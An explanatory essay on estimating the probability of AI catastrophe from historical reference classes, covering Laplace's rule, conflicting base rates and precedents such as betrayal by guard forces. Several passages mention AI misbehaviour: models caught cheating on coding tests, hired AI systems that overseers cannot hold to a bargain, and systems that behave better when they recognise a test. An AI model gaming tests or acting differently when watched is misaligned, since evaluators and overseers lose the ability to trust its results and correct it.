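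He also noticed that the answer depends on what counts as one trial. If each AI system carries its own small risk, more systems mean more risk. With a hundred independent systems and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. When he treated every AI company, patent or publication as a separate system, his estimate of the chance of extinction rose by a factor of ten to a hundred. He admits that independence is unrealistic, since a flaw in one system would probably appear in others and a safeguard that works for one may work for many. The conquests raise the same difficulty. If a kingdom drove off ten expeditions and fell to the eleventh, it was defeated in one trial out of eleven if each expedition is a trial, but in one out of one if the kingdom's whole history is a single trial.

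### Which class does AI belong to?

The underlying problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949, is that any single event belongs to many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). For example, a man of sixty who smokes and runs marathons can be counted among smokers, runners or men of sixty, and each group has a different death rate.

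The same AI can be filed in at least four ways. The table applies Laplace's rule to a short, rough count for each.

| AI filed as | Cases | Bad outcomes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new technology | 9 kinds of threatening invention | 0 ended humanity | 9% |
| A new species | 8 great apes | 1 caused many extinctions | 20% |
| A conquest | 8 small expeditions | 3 succeeded | 40% |
| An arms programme | 10 states that built nuclear weapons | 1 used them in war | 17% |

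None of these four percentages is a reliable probability. They are estimates of different things, because the bad outcome changes with the class of precedents, from the end of humanity to the use of a weapon. People who choose a class therefore also choose, often without noticing, what counts as a catastrophe.

Freitas-Groff did not include conquests. He considered using the disappearance of Indigenous peoples and languages, but decided that much of it was absorption into a larger society rather than extinction. A reader suggested other human species, such as the Neanderthals, as a closer match than mammoths because they competed with modern humans for the same things. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and found that perhaps one of about 18 had died out because of modern humans, although climate may explain most of those extinctions. He judged the evidence too unclear to include.

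As Manheim told Barnett, people can always dispute the choice of reference class. Forecasters call this kind of argument "reference class tennis": one person cites the mammoths as a precedent, and another responds with the steam engine.

Freitas-Groff accepts that there is plenty of room for such games but doesn't think they make the exercise useless. Some classes are more plausible than others, and a list of them at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low probability. He agrees with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that people should not use a base rate to end a discussion. This is a good argument for listing the classes, but a weaker one for averaging their base rates.

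The two classes to which he gave the most weight are newly capable species, which average 6.7 per cent, and other extinction threats, which average 0.005 per cent. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean is about 3.3 per cent. If the second class gets nine-tenths of the weight, the mean is 0.7 per cent. Choosing between those weights means deciding whether AI is more like a species that pursues its own ends or an asteroid that has none, and we cannot learn that from the histories of mammoths or asteroids. Someone who has to place a bet may still need the average, but anyone trying to reduce the danger needs to know which features produce it.

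Comparisons within a class can be more useful for that purpose. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 per cent of the large animals died out. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside people or their ancestors for much longer, the figure was 11 to 26 per cent. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the fear that AI could become powerful very quickly. The continents also differed in climate and wildlife, and there are only a few of them, but the comparison suggests that the speed of arrival matters, and that is something people could change.

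### Ten hired powers that turned

The LessWrong essay that pairs thirteen dangers of superintelligence with past harms does not try to calculate a probability. It states each danger in general terms, explains why a capable AI might bring it about, and lists similar cases from history, biology and business.

One danger is that people will hire powerful AI systems to guard or run things and be unable to hold them to the bargain. The essay gives ten precedents. Rome's Praetorian Guard, which existed to protect the emperors, murdered one who tried to discipline it and later auctioned the throne. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and raised them in barracks as their personal slaves, so that these soldiers, the Janissaries, would be loyal to nobody else. The Janissaries later killed a sultan who wanted reform. The most recent precedent is Microsoft, which supplied the operating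 system for IBM's personal computer and ended up controlling the standard and taking much of the profit.

By Laplace's rule, ten betrayals in ten cases would give a probability of 11 ÷ 12, or 92 per cent, that the next guard force would turn. The essay does not claim this, and the figure is not credible because the essay leaves out the guards who stayed loyal. In 1527, for example, most of the pope's Swiss Guard died defending him during the sack of Rome. If history contains 200 comparable forces and only those ten turned, the same rule gives about 5 per cent.

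The best defence of the catalogue is that one case is enough to show that something can happen. The Janissaries refute the claim that a careful enough upbringing guarantees loyalty. They do not show that training will fail with AI, because developers can alter a system's network directly, and no sultan could alter a soldier's brain that way.

Another precedent resembles an AI that learns to raise its score instead of doing its job. Buyers in China tested milk powder for nitrogen as a measure of its protein, so some suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk. The powder passed the test, but babies who drank it suffered kidney damage, and some died. Counting more food scandals would add little, because researchers have already caught AI models cheating on coding tests and can study that behaviour directly.

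### Estimates that do not come from counts

Most published estimates of the danger from AI do not rest on precedents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, reports that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom), a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that there are no historical precedents, or even close analogies, from which to infer it. The spread of Freitas-Groff's figures supports this as a claim about probabilities, although history can still teach us something about AI.

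People also give different numbers because they are answering different questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single figure is informative only if it comes with a period, a definition of the outcome, the evidence behind it and assumptions about how people will use AI. Freitas-Groff states a period and an outcome. His extinction figures leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so he thinks the total existential risk is higher.

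Asking more forecasters does not make up for missing cases. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers, and its title gives the result. The answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included people's earlier guesses about the risk.

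### When counting does help

An insurer can tolerate the reference class problem that Reichenbach described because it makes many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistics alone cannot settle the probability for one individual, but can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* even argues that the choice of class is not really a problem, since people construct probabilities from models and can compare them with observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives many events a 20 per cent chance, about a fifth of them should happen. Nobody can check a forecast about the first superintelligence this way, because that event will happen only once.

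A count of conquests would be more useful if a historian decided which kinds of cases to count before looking at the outcomes. She could start with the contracts that the Spanish Crown signed with many would-be conquerors before they sailed, and find out what happened to each expedition. This sample would leave out Cortés, who had no such contract when he left Cuba. She would also need many cases that were mostly independent, because ten expeditions that failed because of the same faulty map would provide little more evidence than one.

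Even a perfect count of precedents would apply to AI only if the same causes were plausibly at work. Many expeditions failed because of storms or hunger, which would not stop a computer program, so the overall success rate would be the wrong number to use.

Tests of AI systems come closer to meeting these conditions. Developers can decide what counts as a failure, then put a system in the same invented situation thousands of times. The failure rate they find applies to that system in that situation, and it will be too low if the system behaves better when it recognises a test.
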